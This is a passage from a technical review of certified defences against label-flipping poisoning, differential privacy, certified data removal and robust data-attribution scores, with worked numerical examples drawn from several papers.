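When an attacker could choose flips separately for each test node, four flips were enough to change any prediction of any graph network tested. On the six-class version of Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN classified 66% of test nodes correctly, but only 11% were both correct and safe from a single flip among 120 labels. For SGC, the figures were 65% and 35%.

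Between three and six flips, the shares in the table hardly fall. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau for most architectures, most clearly on the political blogs, where the GCN's share stayed at 42% as the flipped fraction rose from 10% to 30%. They do not know the cause. One possible explanation is that a moderate number of flips can make the model predict the same class for every node, which leaves the predictions for nodes already assigned to that class unchanged. An attacker would have to swap the two classes to change those predictions too, which takes many more flips.

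Exact answers are useful for comparing architectures. With a loose certificate, a low score might mean either that a network is fragile or that the bound is poor for that kind of network. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that:

- Using the links helped against weak attacks, and the MLP was usually the most fragile model. Denser graphs, and graphs in which linked nodes tend to share a class, also gave more robust predictions. Against strong attacks, the advantage could reverse, as in the last row of the table.
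- Dropping the ReLU function often helped. On one kind of artificial graph, 82% of SGC's predictions survived flips of 15% of the labels, compared with 48% for the GCN.
- Extra layers generally made predictions less robust or had little effect. An exception was the GCN on Cora-ML, where four hidden layers did better than one against weak attacks.

No architecture was best on every dataset. Many of the differences between graph networks were smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the rankings are not certain even though the certificates are exact.

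Certifying one prediction on the two-class citation networks took a few seconds to a few minutes. The collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average, and in rare cases up to three days.

### An exact answer in polynomial time

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a setting in which the hard part of LabelCert disappears. Their method, ScaLabelCert, requires that

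C · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every training sample i

The left side is the largest margin sample i could have under any labels. If no margin can exceed 1, all the weights equal C for any labels. Retraining on flipped labels then leaves the weights unchanged, and the prediction is the sign of Σ yᵢQₜᵢ, where only the labels yᵢ have changed. Each training label counts in proportion to the kernel value between its sample and the test input, much as in a nearest-neighbour method.

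Suppose six training samples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3 to this sum, where positive numbers favour the predicted class. The sum is 12, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label that contributes 5 lowers the sum to 2, so no single flip can change the prediction. Also flipping the label that contributes 4 lowers it to −6, so the certified radius is exactly 1. As in linear regression, sorting the contributions finds the worst flips in time proportional to n log n for n samples.

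With more than two classes, each class's score is the sum of the kernel values of the samples with that label. For each rival class, the method counts the label flips needed for the rival's score to overtake the predicted class's score. Changing a sample's label from the predicted class to the rival narrows the gap by twice that sample's kernel value, while changing it from a third class to the rival narrows the gap by the kernel value. The smallest count over all rivals gives the exact radius.

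The same approach works for networks trained with squared error and a penalty of strength λ. Their predictions are also weighted sums of the labels, with weights (Q + λI)⁻¹Qₜ, so C does not have to be small. Computing these weights requires the kernel values for all pairs of training samples, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran this version on unsplit data only for the 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7.

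The hinge-loss version scales to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, where it certified some correct predictions against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. That would not cover the earlier example, in which replacing all the recorded labels with a classifier's predictions changed 1,500 of them. If the new labels are already known, however, no worst-case search is needed, because recomputing the sum gives the new prediction directly.

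ScaLabelCert gets this speed by restricting the model. A small C means strong regularisation, which can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive. Their CIFAR-10 network also takes its inputs from SimCLR, a method that learns image features without labels, and has one hidden layer with no activation function, so the certified part is in effect a linear classifier on fixed features.

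### Exact for which network?

LabelCert and ScaLabelCert are exact for infinitely wide networks, but any network trained in practice has finite width. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound for the finite case. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most order ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows.

For w = 1,000, ln w/√w is 0.22, but the bound also contains an unknown constant, so 0.22 is not the size of the gap. An appendix to the same paper derives a rate of ln w/w, with a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that work on the NTK has generally not calculated these constants.

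The paper describes the certificate as incomplete for a network that is not wide enough, meaning that it may understate the network's robustness. But the certificate may also overstate robustness. If the worst flips leave the infinite network's output at 0.01 and the finite network's output differs by 0.05, the finite network's prediction could change even though it was certified as safe. A known limit on the gap between the two outputs would fix this if it held for every allowed set of labels, because one could then require the worst-case output to stay above that limit instead of above zero.

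The fixed kernel is also a substantial simplification. An ordinary network's gradients change during training as it learns new features, and a label flip could affect which features it learns. The certificates don't account for this effect.

### One flip, one vote

Certificates from voting ensembles do not depend on network width. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one network on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. Unlike the components of the diffusion ensembles described earlier, these networks share no training samples, so one flipped label can change at most one vote.

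Suppose 70 of 100 members vote for class A and 30 for class B. Each flip can at worst move one vote from A to B, so after 19 flips A still leads by at least 51 to 49. A twentieth flip can produce a tie at 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the smaller index, so the prediction survives 20 flips if A comes before B in the list of classes, and only 19 otherwise. In general, the guaranteed number of flips is

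⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the one that gives the smallest result determines the guarantee.

The proof works for any learning method, including ordinary finite networks, provided that the members train deterministically and that flipping a label doesn't move its sample to another part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seeds and the order of the samples, and they assign images to parts by sorting them on their pixel values, without using the labels.

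When only labels can change, the images can be trusted, so all the members can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. Each member then uses only the labels in its own part. The table shows results for this version. The median is the number of flips at which half of all test images are still certified and correctly classified.

| Dataset | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median flips |
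|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Adding members raises the limit on the guarantee, which is half the number of members, but leaves each member fewer labels to train on. With 3,000 members on MNIST, each has only 20 labels and its accuracy falls to 58%, though the vote makes up for much of this loss.

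Levine and Feizi's method needs the shared features to reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without them, it can also protect against inserted and deleted images, but an ensemble of 50 classifiers reached only 70% accuracy, with a median guarantee of nine insertions or deletions.

### Random label noise

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier designed to be insensitive to individual labels. The method flips each training label with probability q, trains a model, predicts the class of a test input, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction. An attacker who changes r labels beforehand only slightly alters the distribution of the noisy datasets, so the attack cannot change a prediction with a large enough majority.

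If the winning class has probability p in a two-class problem, the prediction cannot change as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

For p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, this guarantees that the prediction stays the same under up to 19 label flips. With q = 0.45, the guarantee would cover 80 flips if p stayed the same, but more noise usually lowers p. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p but takes more computation.

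Training thousands of models is unnecessary if the classifier is a least-squares fit on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the labels, so Rosenfeld and colleagues can bound the effect of the random flips mathematically. This makes the certificate a proof instead of a statistical estimate from sampled models. The table shows the results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. The undefended network's figures come from an attack, so its true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

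| Flips among 13,007 labels | Undefended network, under attack | Certified, q = 0.3 | Certified, q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| 100 | 92% | 89% | 75% |
| 500 | 47% | 75% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 57% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 41% | 60% |

The result in the last row is modest, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time no matter which labels were flipped. The guarantee is more useful on the small dataset of dogs and fish that Koh and Liang used. Flipping at most 23 of its 1,800 labels was enough to change over 99% of an undefended network's predictions. With very little noise, the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81% of test images under the same number of flips.

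On MNIST with all ten digits, voting did much better than smoothing. Levine and Feizi report a median of 645 flips at 93.9% accuracy for their ensemble of 3,000. The smoothed classifier from Rosenfeld and colleagues had a median below 200 and accuracy below 60% even without an attack. Part of this difference comes from the features, because Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 simple components of the images while Levine and Feizi used a deep network. On CIFAR-10, where both teams used SimCLR features, the gap was smaller, with medians of 392 for voting and 175 for smoothing.

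Levine and Feizi also showed that learning from unlabelled data can reduce the influence of labels. To distinguish the digits 1 and 7, they grouped the training images into two clusters by appearance and used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. This classifier was 95.5% accurate, and no prediction could change unless an attacker flipped more than 5,952 labels, or 46% of the total. The approach works only when the classes already form separate clusters.

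### Looking inside the members

The voting certificate assumes that a single flip can change any member's vote. This is plausible for a member trained on 20 labels but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, therefore calculates how many flips each member can tolerate without changing its vote and combines the results.

Suppose ten members vote 7 to 3 and ties go to the leading class. An attacker has to change three votes, so the ordinary certificate guarantees the prediction against two flipped labels. If switching the three most fragile members to the rival class takes 20, 25 and 30 flips, the attacker needs 75 flips, and the guarantee rises to 74.

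With more than two classes, a vote can also move from the leader to a class other than the rival, which narrows the lead by one vote instead of two but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination of vote changes that erases the lead with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and EnsembleCert solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of members. When ScaLabelCert supplied the members' counts, certification on CIFAR-10 took about 5 seconds per test image for 50 members and just under two minutes for 500.

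On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten strongly regularised wide networks had a median guarantee of 219 label flips, while an ensemble of 1,000 had 173. On MNIST, 12 members gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. When the regularisation was weak, the members were fragile, so analysing them individually added little and larger ensembles did better.

The CIFAR-10 result does not beat the best voting ensemble. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 members reached a median of 392, even though they counted all test images and Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones. But the comparison does show that splitting the data can lose the robustness of a stable learning method. In several of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' tests, a single model trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On the digits 1 and 7, the single model had a certified accuracy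 of nearly 80% at a number of flips that reduced the best ensemble's to zero.

Most of these gains rely on infinitely wide members, so they have the same gap for finite networks as LabelCert. To avoid this gap, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried finite linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, certifying each with interval bounds on its parameters. This again improved considerably on the ordinary voting certificate, but the interval calculation must be repeated for each possible number of flips and was so slow that they tested only small ensembles.

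## Differential privacy and certified removal

Rosenfeld and colleagues made predictions stable by training on randomly altered labels. Differential privacy also uses randomness, but its guarantee applies to the trained parameters θ. Training has to be random enough that someone who sees θ can't tell with confidence whether a particular sample was in the dataset.

### A bound on probabilities

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one sample and every set S of parameter vectors,

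P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Sosnin and colleagues define D′ as D with one sample replaced. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, define it as D with one sample added or removed. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the same ε is a stronger guarantee when it covers replacement.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one sample can make any outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An observer who gives even odds that a record was in the dataset can become at most 73% sure of it after seeing θ. A positive δ allows a small probability that this limit fails.

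The guarantee limits how much replacing a sample changes the distribution of θ, but two trained parameter vectors can still be far apart. In the earlier logistic regression with n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and inputs of norm at most 1, replacing a sample moves θ by at most 0.02. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 to each parameter gives ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001. With 100 parameters, two runs on identical data then typically end about 1 apart, which is about fifty times the farthest that replacing a sample could move θ without the noise.

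### Clipping and noise

For a deep network, no comparable bound on the final θ is available. The standard method, DP-SGD, therefore limits each sample's effect at every training step:

1. Compute each sample's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
2. Average the gradients over the batch of b samples. Replacing one sample removes a vector of length at most C and adds another, so the average moves by at most 2C/b.
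3. Add Gaussian noise to every entry of the average, with a standard deviation proportional to 2C/b, and update θ.
4. Keep account of the total privacy loss over all steps.

Suppose C = 1, b = 1,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The average then moves by at most 0.002. One step that uses the sample has ε = 0.34 at δ = 0.00001. A hundred such steps together have ε = 4.4 at the same δ, which is about 13 times as much rather than 100 times, because the ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of steps.

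This works without convexity because the limit 2C/b holds for every θ. The noise at each step masks any early difference between two runs, so there is no need to track how that difference grows, as interval methods must.

The calculation assumes that an observer sees θ after every step, which is usually too pessimistic. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) also calculates the loss for an observer who sees only the final θ of a regularised linear regression. In the paper's test, this lowered the bound by only about 2.4%.

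The noise reduces the model's accuracy. With a million parameters, noise of 0.02 per entry has a total length of about 20, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1.

To find a lower bound on ε, an auditor chooses unusual samples, called canaries, randomly includes each one in the training data or leaves it out, and tries to infer from the trained model which were included. The auditor's success rate determines the bound. Samples with flipped labels are common canaries. Testing one canary at a time can take thousands of training runs, so newer audits use many in a single run, but similar canaries then make one another harder to detect. To reduce this interference, Dagréou and colleagues start from samples with high self-influence and little influence on each other, then adjust them.

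### Several samples at once

Group privacy follows from applying the definition repeatedly. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability ratio is at most e for one changed sample, e² for two and e¹⁰, about 22,000, for ten. This bound allows an outcome's probability to rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 22% when ten samples change.

A positive δ grows even faster than ε as the number of samples increases. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee for k samples as (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and k = 10, the group's δ is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Guaranteeing ε = 1 for all ten samples together means training with ε = 0.1 or less for each, which takes roughly ten times as much noise. The group guarantee is useless for a teacher that replaces all the labels in a large dataset.

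### Protecting labels alone

Replacing a sample can change its input, its label or both, so the differential privacy guarantee covers a label flip at the same ε. Clipping limits the gradient's norm in the same way regardless of what made it large.

If the inputs are public and only the labels are private, less noise is enough. In two-class logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1, replacing a sample can move the batch's average gradient by up to 2/b. Flipping a label changes one sample's gradient by exactly x, as shown earlier, so it moves the average by at most 1/b, and half the noise gives the same ε. Because the inputs are public, learning features from them without labels adds nothing to ε.

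Another option is to flip each binary label with probability q before training, which gives ε = ln((1 − q)/q) for the labels. With q = 0.27, ε is about 1. Because training uses only the randomised labels, any method preserves this guarantee without clipping or further noise. In a medical imaging dataset, for example, this would protect a patient's diagnosis but not the fact that their scan was included.

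### A separate figure for each sample

The ε of DP-SGD must hold even for a sample whose gradient reaches the clipping threshold C every time, although many samples have much shorter gradients. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) proposed calculating a separate privacy bound for each sample.

In the numerical example, removing a sample while still dividing by b moves the average by at most 0.001. Over a hundred steps, this gives ε = 2.0 at δ = 0.00001. If a sample's gradients never exceed 0.1, its own ε is about 0.16.

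A per-sample ε holds only for that sample in that dataset, and publishing it could reveal information about the data. It bounds the effect of removing the sample, so a sample can have a low ε even if flipping its label would raise its gradient norm to the clipping threshold C.

### Adding noise to predictions

A company that keeps θ secret and only answers queries can add the noise to its answers instead. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, one training sample can change the answer by at most 1, so the global sensitivity is 1. The company adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and releases 1 if the result exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At ε = 1, the noise reverses 30% of the answers.

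Most inputs need much less noise than an amount scaled to the global sensitivity, but scaling the noise to the local sensitivity could reveal a record, because the local sensitivity can jump when one entry changes. Nissim and colleagues avoid such jumps by using the smooth sensitivity. It is the maximum, over all possible datasets, of the local sensitivity multiplied by e^(−βn), where n is the number of entries that differ from the actual dataset.

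In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) used Abstract Gradient Training to bound the smooth sensitivity. If its parameter intervals guarantee that replacing up to n training samples cannot change a prediction, the local sensitivity is zero at every dataset that differs from the original in at most n − 1 samples, so the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn).

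With β = ε/6, the method adds Cauchy noise whose scale is 6/ε times this bound. The table shows the result for ε = 1.

| Replacements the prediction provably survives | Scale of the noise | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity, no certificate (Laplace) | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.61 | 44% |
| 13 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.0014 | 0.09% |

Cauchy noise has much heavier tails than Laplace noise, so a certificate that covers only a few replacements gives worse results. The results improve rapidly once the certificate covers more than 13 replacements.

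Wicker and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews. For the scans, they fine-tuned a classifier on 7,754 drusen images, as in the label-flip test described earlier. When few samples could change, well over 90% of its predictions on drusen images were provably stable. Accuracy stayed high at ε up to ten times smaller than with global sensitivity.

A small classifier trained on GPT-2 embeddings of the reviews reached nearly 80% accuracy, and some of its predictions were provably stable under up to 50 changes. For each number of changes considered, training took 55 seconds instead of 25, and about ten such runs were enough to get most of the benefit. Across the experiments, the method reduced the noise by up to a factor of ten and in some cases raised accuracy by more than 25%.

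These gains may be somewhat overstated. The 2024 paper has 2β in the exponent where the later paper by Sosnin and colleagues has β, and the larger exponent permits less noise. The gains were also measured against global sensitivity, while earlier research had generally found that private training works better than private prediction. Each private prediction also weakens the privacy guarantee, whereas a privately trained model can answer any number of queries without weakening it further.

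### Certified removal

Differential privacy protects every sample in advance, but a deletion request comes after training and concerns particular samples. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defined certified removal for this case. It requires the distribution of θ after deletion to be nearly indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense of differential privacy, from that of a model trained without the sample.

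Their method covers regularised linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. It has three parts:

- **Noise during training.** The training objective includes an extra term bᵀθ, where b is a secret vector of random noise.
- **A Newton step.** When a request arrives, one Newton step moves θ close to the minimum for the remaining data.
- **A bound on the error.** The Newton step leaves a small gradient r, and the method bounds its length.

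The resulting θ exactly minimizes the loss with slightly different noise, b − r. If r is small compared with the typical size of the noise, an observer who doesn't know b can't tell an imperfect removal with noise b from a perfect one with noise b − r.

In the earlier four-sample example, the gradient r left after the Newton step is 0.155. Hiding it at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58, and a draw of that size can move θ by about 1. This is almost as much as the sample moved θ (1.27), so the method is impractical here. With thousands of samples, r is usually far smaller.

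The first applications were limited to linear models, including logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network. They also required the optimiser to nearly reach the minimum, because any gradient left after training adds to r. Benarroch and colleagues tested the Newton method on a linear model that estimates depth from image features, with 38,400 training samples. After 1,000 training steps, its certificate had an ε of about 4,000. It became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more.

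Their own method instead follows a sample's effect through training. For each sample, it multiplies the length of the sample's gradient by the learning rate at every step and adds up the results. When someone requests a deletion, it takes a few noisy gradient steps on the remaining data, with noise proportional to that sample's total. If the original training was deterministic, the model needs no noise until the first request.

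On the depth data, the noise needed for a typical sample was one-eleventh of the uniform level that covers every training sample. At ε = 0.1, the typical error was 0.8 to 3.0 metres after most of the deletions examined in detail, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for differentially private training. The proof requires a convex loss, and for noisy training it covers only linear regression. Extending it to deep networks is an open problem.

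### Deletion from neural networks

According to the survey *SoK* (2026), methods with guarantees for non-convex losses typically use noisy fine-tuning, although some extend Newton steps to deep networks. Koloskova and colleagues showed that noisy fine-tuning needs no assumptions about the loss function. If θ is longer than C₀, they shorten it to that length, so the starting points from training with and without the deleted samples are at most 2C₀ apart. They then fine-tune on the remaining data with clipped gradients and noise. The deleted samples can affect the result only through the starting point, and each noisy step hides more of that effect. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores accuracy.

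One experiment removed the influence of a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a small network with 20,000 parameters, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, but it then recovered faster than accuracy rose in a network trained from scratch. Another experiment used fixed features from a large pre-trained network and removed the influence of samples only from the three layers on top.

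| Network | Accuracy reached | Epochs with noisy fine-tuning | Epochs with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 10 | 18 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 23 | 30 |
| Layers on fixed features, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 9 | about 10 |
| Layers on fixed features, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 32 | 34 |

The savings were small at the higher accuracies. Differentially private training did much worse, because its guarantee had to cover all the deleted samples as a group. On CIFAR-100 it never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

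Noisy fine-tuning is harder to use on larger networks because the norm of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

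They also argue against guarantees of this kind in general. The proof covers any two starting points of length at most C₀, so it also covers an untrained network. If a fixed number of steps from the trained model reliably gives an accurate model, the same steps from an untrained one must do so almost as reliably, so retraining would be just as fast. Koloskova and colleagues explain their savings by saying that the model keeps useful information through the noisy steps. The argument casts doubt on this explanation too, because their certificate implies that an untrained network given the same treatment should recover almost as well.

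Dolgova and Stich instead divide the parameter space into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. They also replace C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one class of CIFAR-10, the resulting model had 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the procedure took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. Several methods without guarantees reached over 90% in under three minutes.

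The new certificate relies on a distance estimated from ten pairs of training runs. If the true distance is larger than the estimate, the stated ε is too small. One can recalculate ε later for the same model, but the guarantee still relies on an estimate, whereas a proof needs a sound bound on the distance.

### From parameters to predictions

Sosnin and colleagues object that certified deletion methods focus on the distance between parameter vectors, which doesn't directly limit changes in predictions. They are right about distances, as the examples of swapped hidden units and near-ties showed. Their objection applies less to a bound on probabilities, because that bound also holds for anything computed from θ. If a model trained without a sample would give a particular answer with probability 99%, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0 a model trained with it gives a different answer at most about 2.7%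 of the time.

Differential privacy doesn't ensure that a model's predictions are accurate, since a model made of pure noise satisfies every privacy guarantee. It also doesn't show that a particular trained model would have made the same prediction without the sample.

Abstract Gradient Training can show that removing any set of up to n training samples would not change an individual prediction. A company can then keep giving that prediction while up to n deletion requests are waiting. This would help with SISA, a deletion method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a model offline to retrain it when someone deletes one of its samples. Without this guarantee, an attacker could shut down the whole service by requesting deletions from every part at once.

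But even when the answer is stable, the record's effect on θ remains until the company retrains, and someone who obtained the parameters might still be able to detect it.

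## Certified ranges for data-attribution scores

A company might use attribution scores to decide which samples to delete or which contributors to pay. But attribution methods compute these scores from the training data, so a change to the data can change the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant in distributed training can exploit this by adding small batches of synthetic samples. The participant raised its own score and rearranged the others' scores without reducing the model's accuracy.

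A certificate for a score would be an interval that contains the score after any allowed change to the data. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, propose such intervals for convex models and for a method called TRAK.

### How TRAK scores a sample

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduce a trained network to a logistic regression, where a Newton step approximates the leave-one-out effect. They describe the network by f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−f)), as in two-class logistic regression. The method has four main parts:

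1. **Linearise the network.** Near the trained parameters θ*, f is roughly f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*). This is linear in θ, and the gradient ∇f takes the place of the input x.
2. **Compress the gradients.** Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix leaves k numbers, the feature vector φ. If k is large enough, the inner products between gradients stay almost the same.
3. **Solve the regression.** The score of sample i for a test point z is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where the rows of Φ are the training samples' feature vectors.
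4. **Average and trim.** TRAK averages over several networks trained on random subsets, then sets small scores to zero.

The score omits the Newton step's division by 1 − hᵢ. Park and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference in their tests, but in the four-sample examples the division accounted for most of the outlier's estimated effect.

"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tested its scores by training networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and checking whether the summed scores of the samples in each half predicted the network's outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained networks, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Because the test makes large random changes to the data, it gives little evidence about the accuracy of one sample's score.

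### What the theory of TRAK predicts

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculated a training sample's true influence, which is how much leaving it out changes the output for a test point, and the size of the error each part of TRAK adds. They compared two extremes, a test point identical to the removed sample and one unrelated to the training data. In the table, n is the number of samples, d is the number of parameters and β* is the true parameter vector. The entries omit constants and logarithms.

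| Quantity | Test point is the removed sample | Unrelated test point |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearising | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the Newton step | ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |
| Score after compression to k numbers | (k/d)·‖β*‖²/n | √(k/d)·‖β*‖/n |

With ‖β*‖² = 100 and n = 10,000, removing a sample changes the output by about 0.01 on the sample itself and by at most about 0.001 on an unrelated point. The linearisation error can be as large as the influence, so the size of a score is unreliable. But a sample's score on itself is still about ten times its score on an unrelated point, which is enough to tell the two apart.

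Compressing d parameters to k numbers multiplies this factor by √(k/d), so k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖² to keep the two groups separate. For a network with ten million parameters compressed to 10,000 numbers, √(k/d) is about 1/32, so ‖β*‖ would have to be well above 32.

Tong and colleagues also compared TRAK with retraining on CIFAR-10, using a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the training image with the most positive influence among 100 candidates. The approximation chose the same image as retraining 75 times without compression, 68 times with k = 1,350, and 26 times with k = 450. TRAK is therefore better at separating strong influences from negligible ones than at ranking samples exactly. The theorems assume fewer parameters than samples and a well-conditioned Hessian, and most deep networks meet neither condition.

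### The range of a score in a convex model

Li, Li and Chen define the allowed changes by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. Each of n samples carries probability 1/n, so with n = 50,000 and a limit of ε = 0.001, one could move every sample by 0.001 or a single sample by 50.

For a convex model, they consider the influence function's score for sample i on a test point, −g_testᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where the g's are loss gradients and H is the Hessian. The range of the score runs from its lowest to its highest value over all distributions within ε of the training data. To approximate it, they calculate how fast the score changes as probability shifts towards a point z. This rate is the sensitivity kernel:

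S(z) = uᵀ(H_z − H)v + wᵀH_test v + uᵀHᵢw

Here u, v and w are H⁻¹ times the gradients at the test point, sample i and z, respectively, and H_test, Hᵢ and H_z are the Hessians of the loss at those points. The first term of S reflects the change in average curvature when z gets more weight. The other two terms arise because θ moves, which changes the gradients at the test point and at sample i.

The Lipschitz constant L of S is the largest ratio of |S(z) − S(z′)| to the distance between z and z′. Li, Li and Chen give the range as the original score ± εL, with an error of order ε².

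This interval is not a sound bound, and a logistic regression with only an intercept is a counterexample. The model learns the share q of labels that are 1, and the influence score of a sample labelled 1 on a test point labelled 1 is 1 − 1/q. If 20 of 100 labels are 1, the score is −4. Let the labels 0 and 1 be a distance of 1 apart, so that flipping one label corresponds to ε = 0.01. The kernel gives L = 10 and an interval from −4.1 to −3.9. But flipping one label changes q to 0.19 or 0.21, and the score to −4.26 or −3.76, both of which are outside the interval.

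The kernel omits the term for how each sample's p(1 − p), and with it H, changes when θ moves. Including this term gives L = 25 and an interval from −4.25 to −3.75. The remaining miss, −4.26 against −4.25, comes from ignoring terms of order ε², which become negligible relative to the interval's width as ε shrinks. The omitted term does not, because it and the width are both of order ε. It is zero for squared error, where H doesn't depend on θ.

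Even for squared error, S grows with the square of the input, so L is finite only if the inputs are bounded. The algorithm also estimates L from pairs of training points, and this estimate can be too low. For S(z) = z² and training points at 0, 1 and 2, the largest slope between any two of them is 3, but the slope of S at z = 2 is 4.

The general inequality behind the method is sound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves that the average loss under any distribution within distance ε of the observed one can exceed the observed average by at most ε times the Lipschitz constant, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the same bound. According to *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024), a weaker constant taken at the data points is enough. Computing that constant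 still requires comparing each training point with every possible point, so comparing only pairs of training points is not sufficient.

Li, Li and Chen also state that a wide enough interval contains the leave-one-out influence. They show that removing a sample keeps the distribution within the allowed distance, but they do not prove that the interval contains the influence.

### Why ordinary distance certifies nothing

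For the deep-network test, Li, Li and Chen took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, on CIFAR-10. They used a simplified TRAK score, φ_testᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ. The feature covariance Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training samples plus λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ = 0.0001.

Dividing by Q makes the score very sensitive in directions where the features hardly vary. Suppose Q is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001, and both φ_test and φᵢ equal (1, 0.01). The score is 1²/1 + 0.01²/0.0001 = 2. Raising the first entry of φᵢ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, while raising the second by the same amount raises it by 1. A certificate based on ordinary distance has to allow for the worse direction for every change of that length.

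In the ResNet-18 test, the largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest. Li, Li and Chen report that this inflated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 10,000, to 77 million. With a constant that large, all the intervals overlapped, so none of the rankings could be certified.

The factor of 10,000 is 1/λ, so it depends on the chosen value of λ. Here φ is the gradient of the loss, which contains p − e_y, whose ten entries always sum to zero. As a result, φ has no component along 513 of the 5,130 directions for any image or label, and the eigenvalue in those directions is exactly λ. A bound that allows movement in them covers changes that no data could cause.

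### A distance scaled by the covariance

Li, Li and Chen replace ordinary distance with

d(z, z′) = √((φ − φ′)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − φ′))

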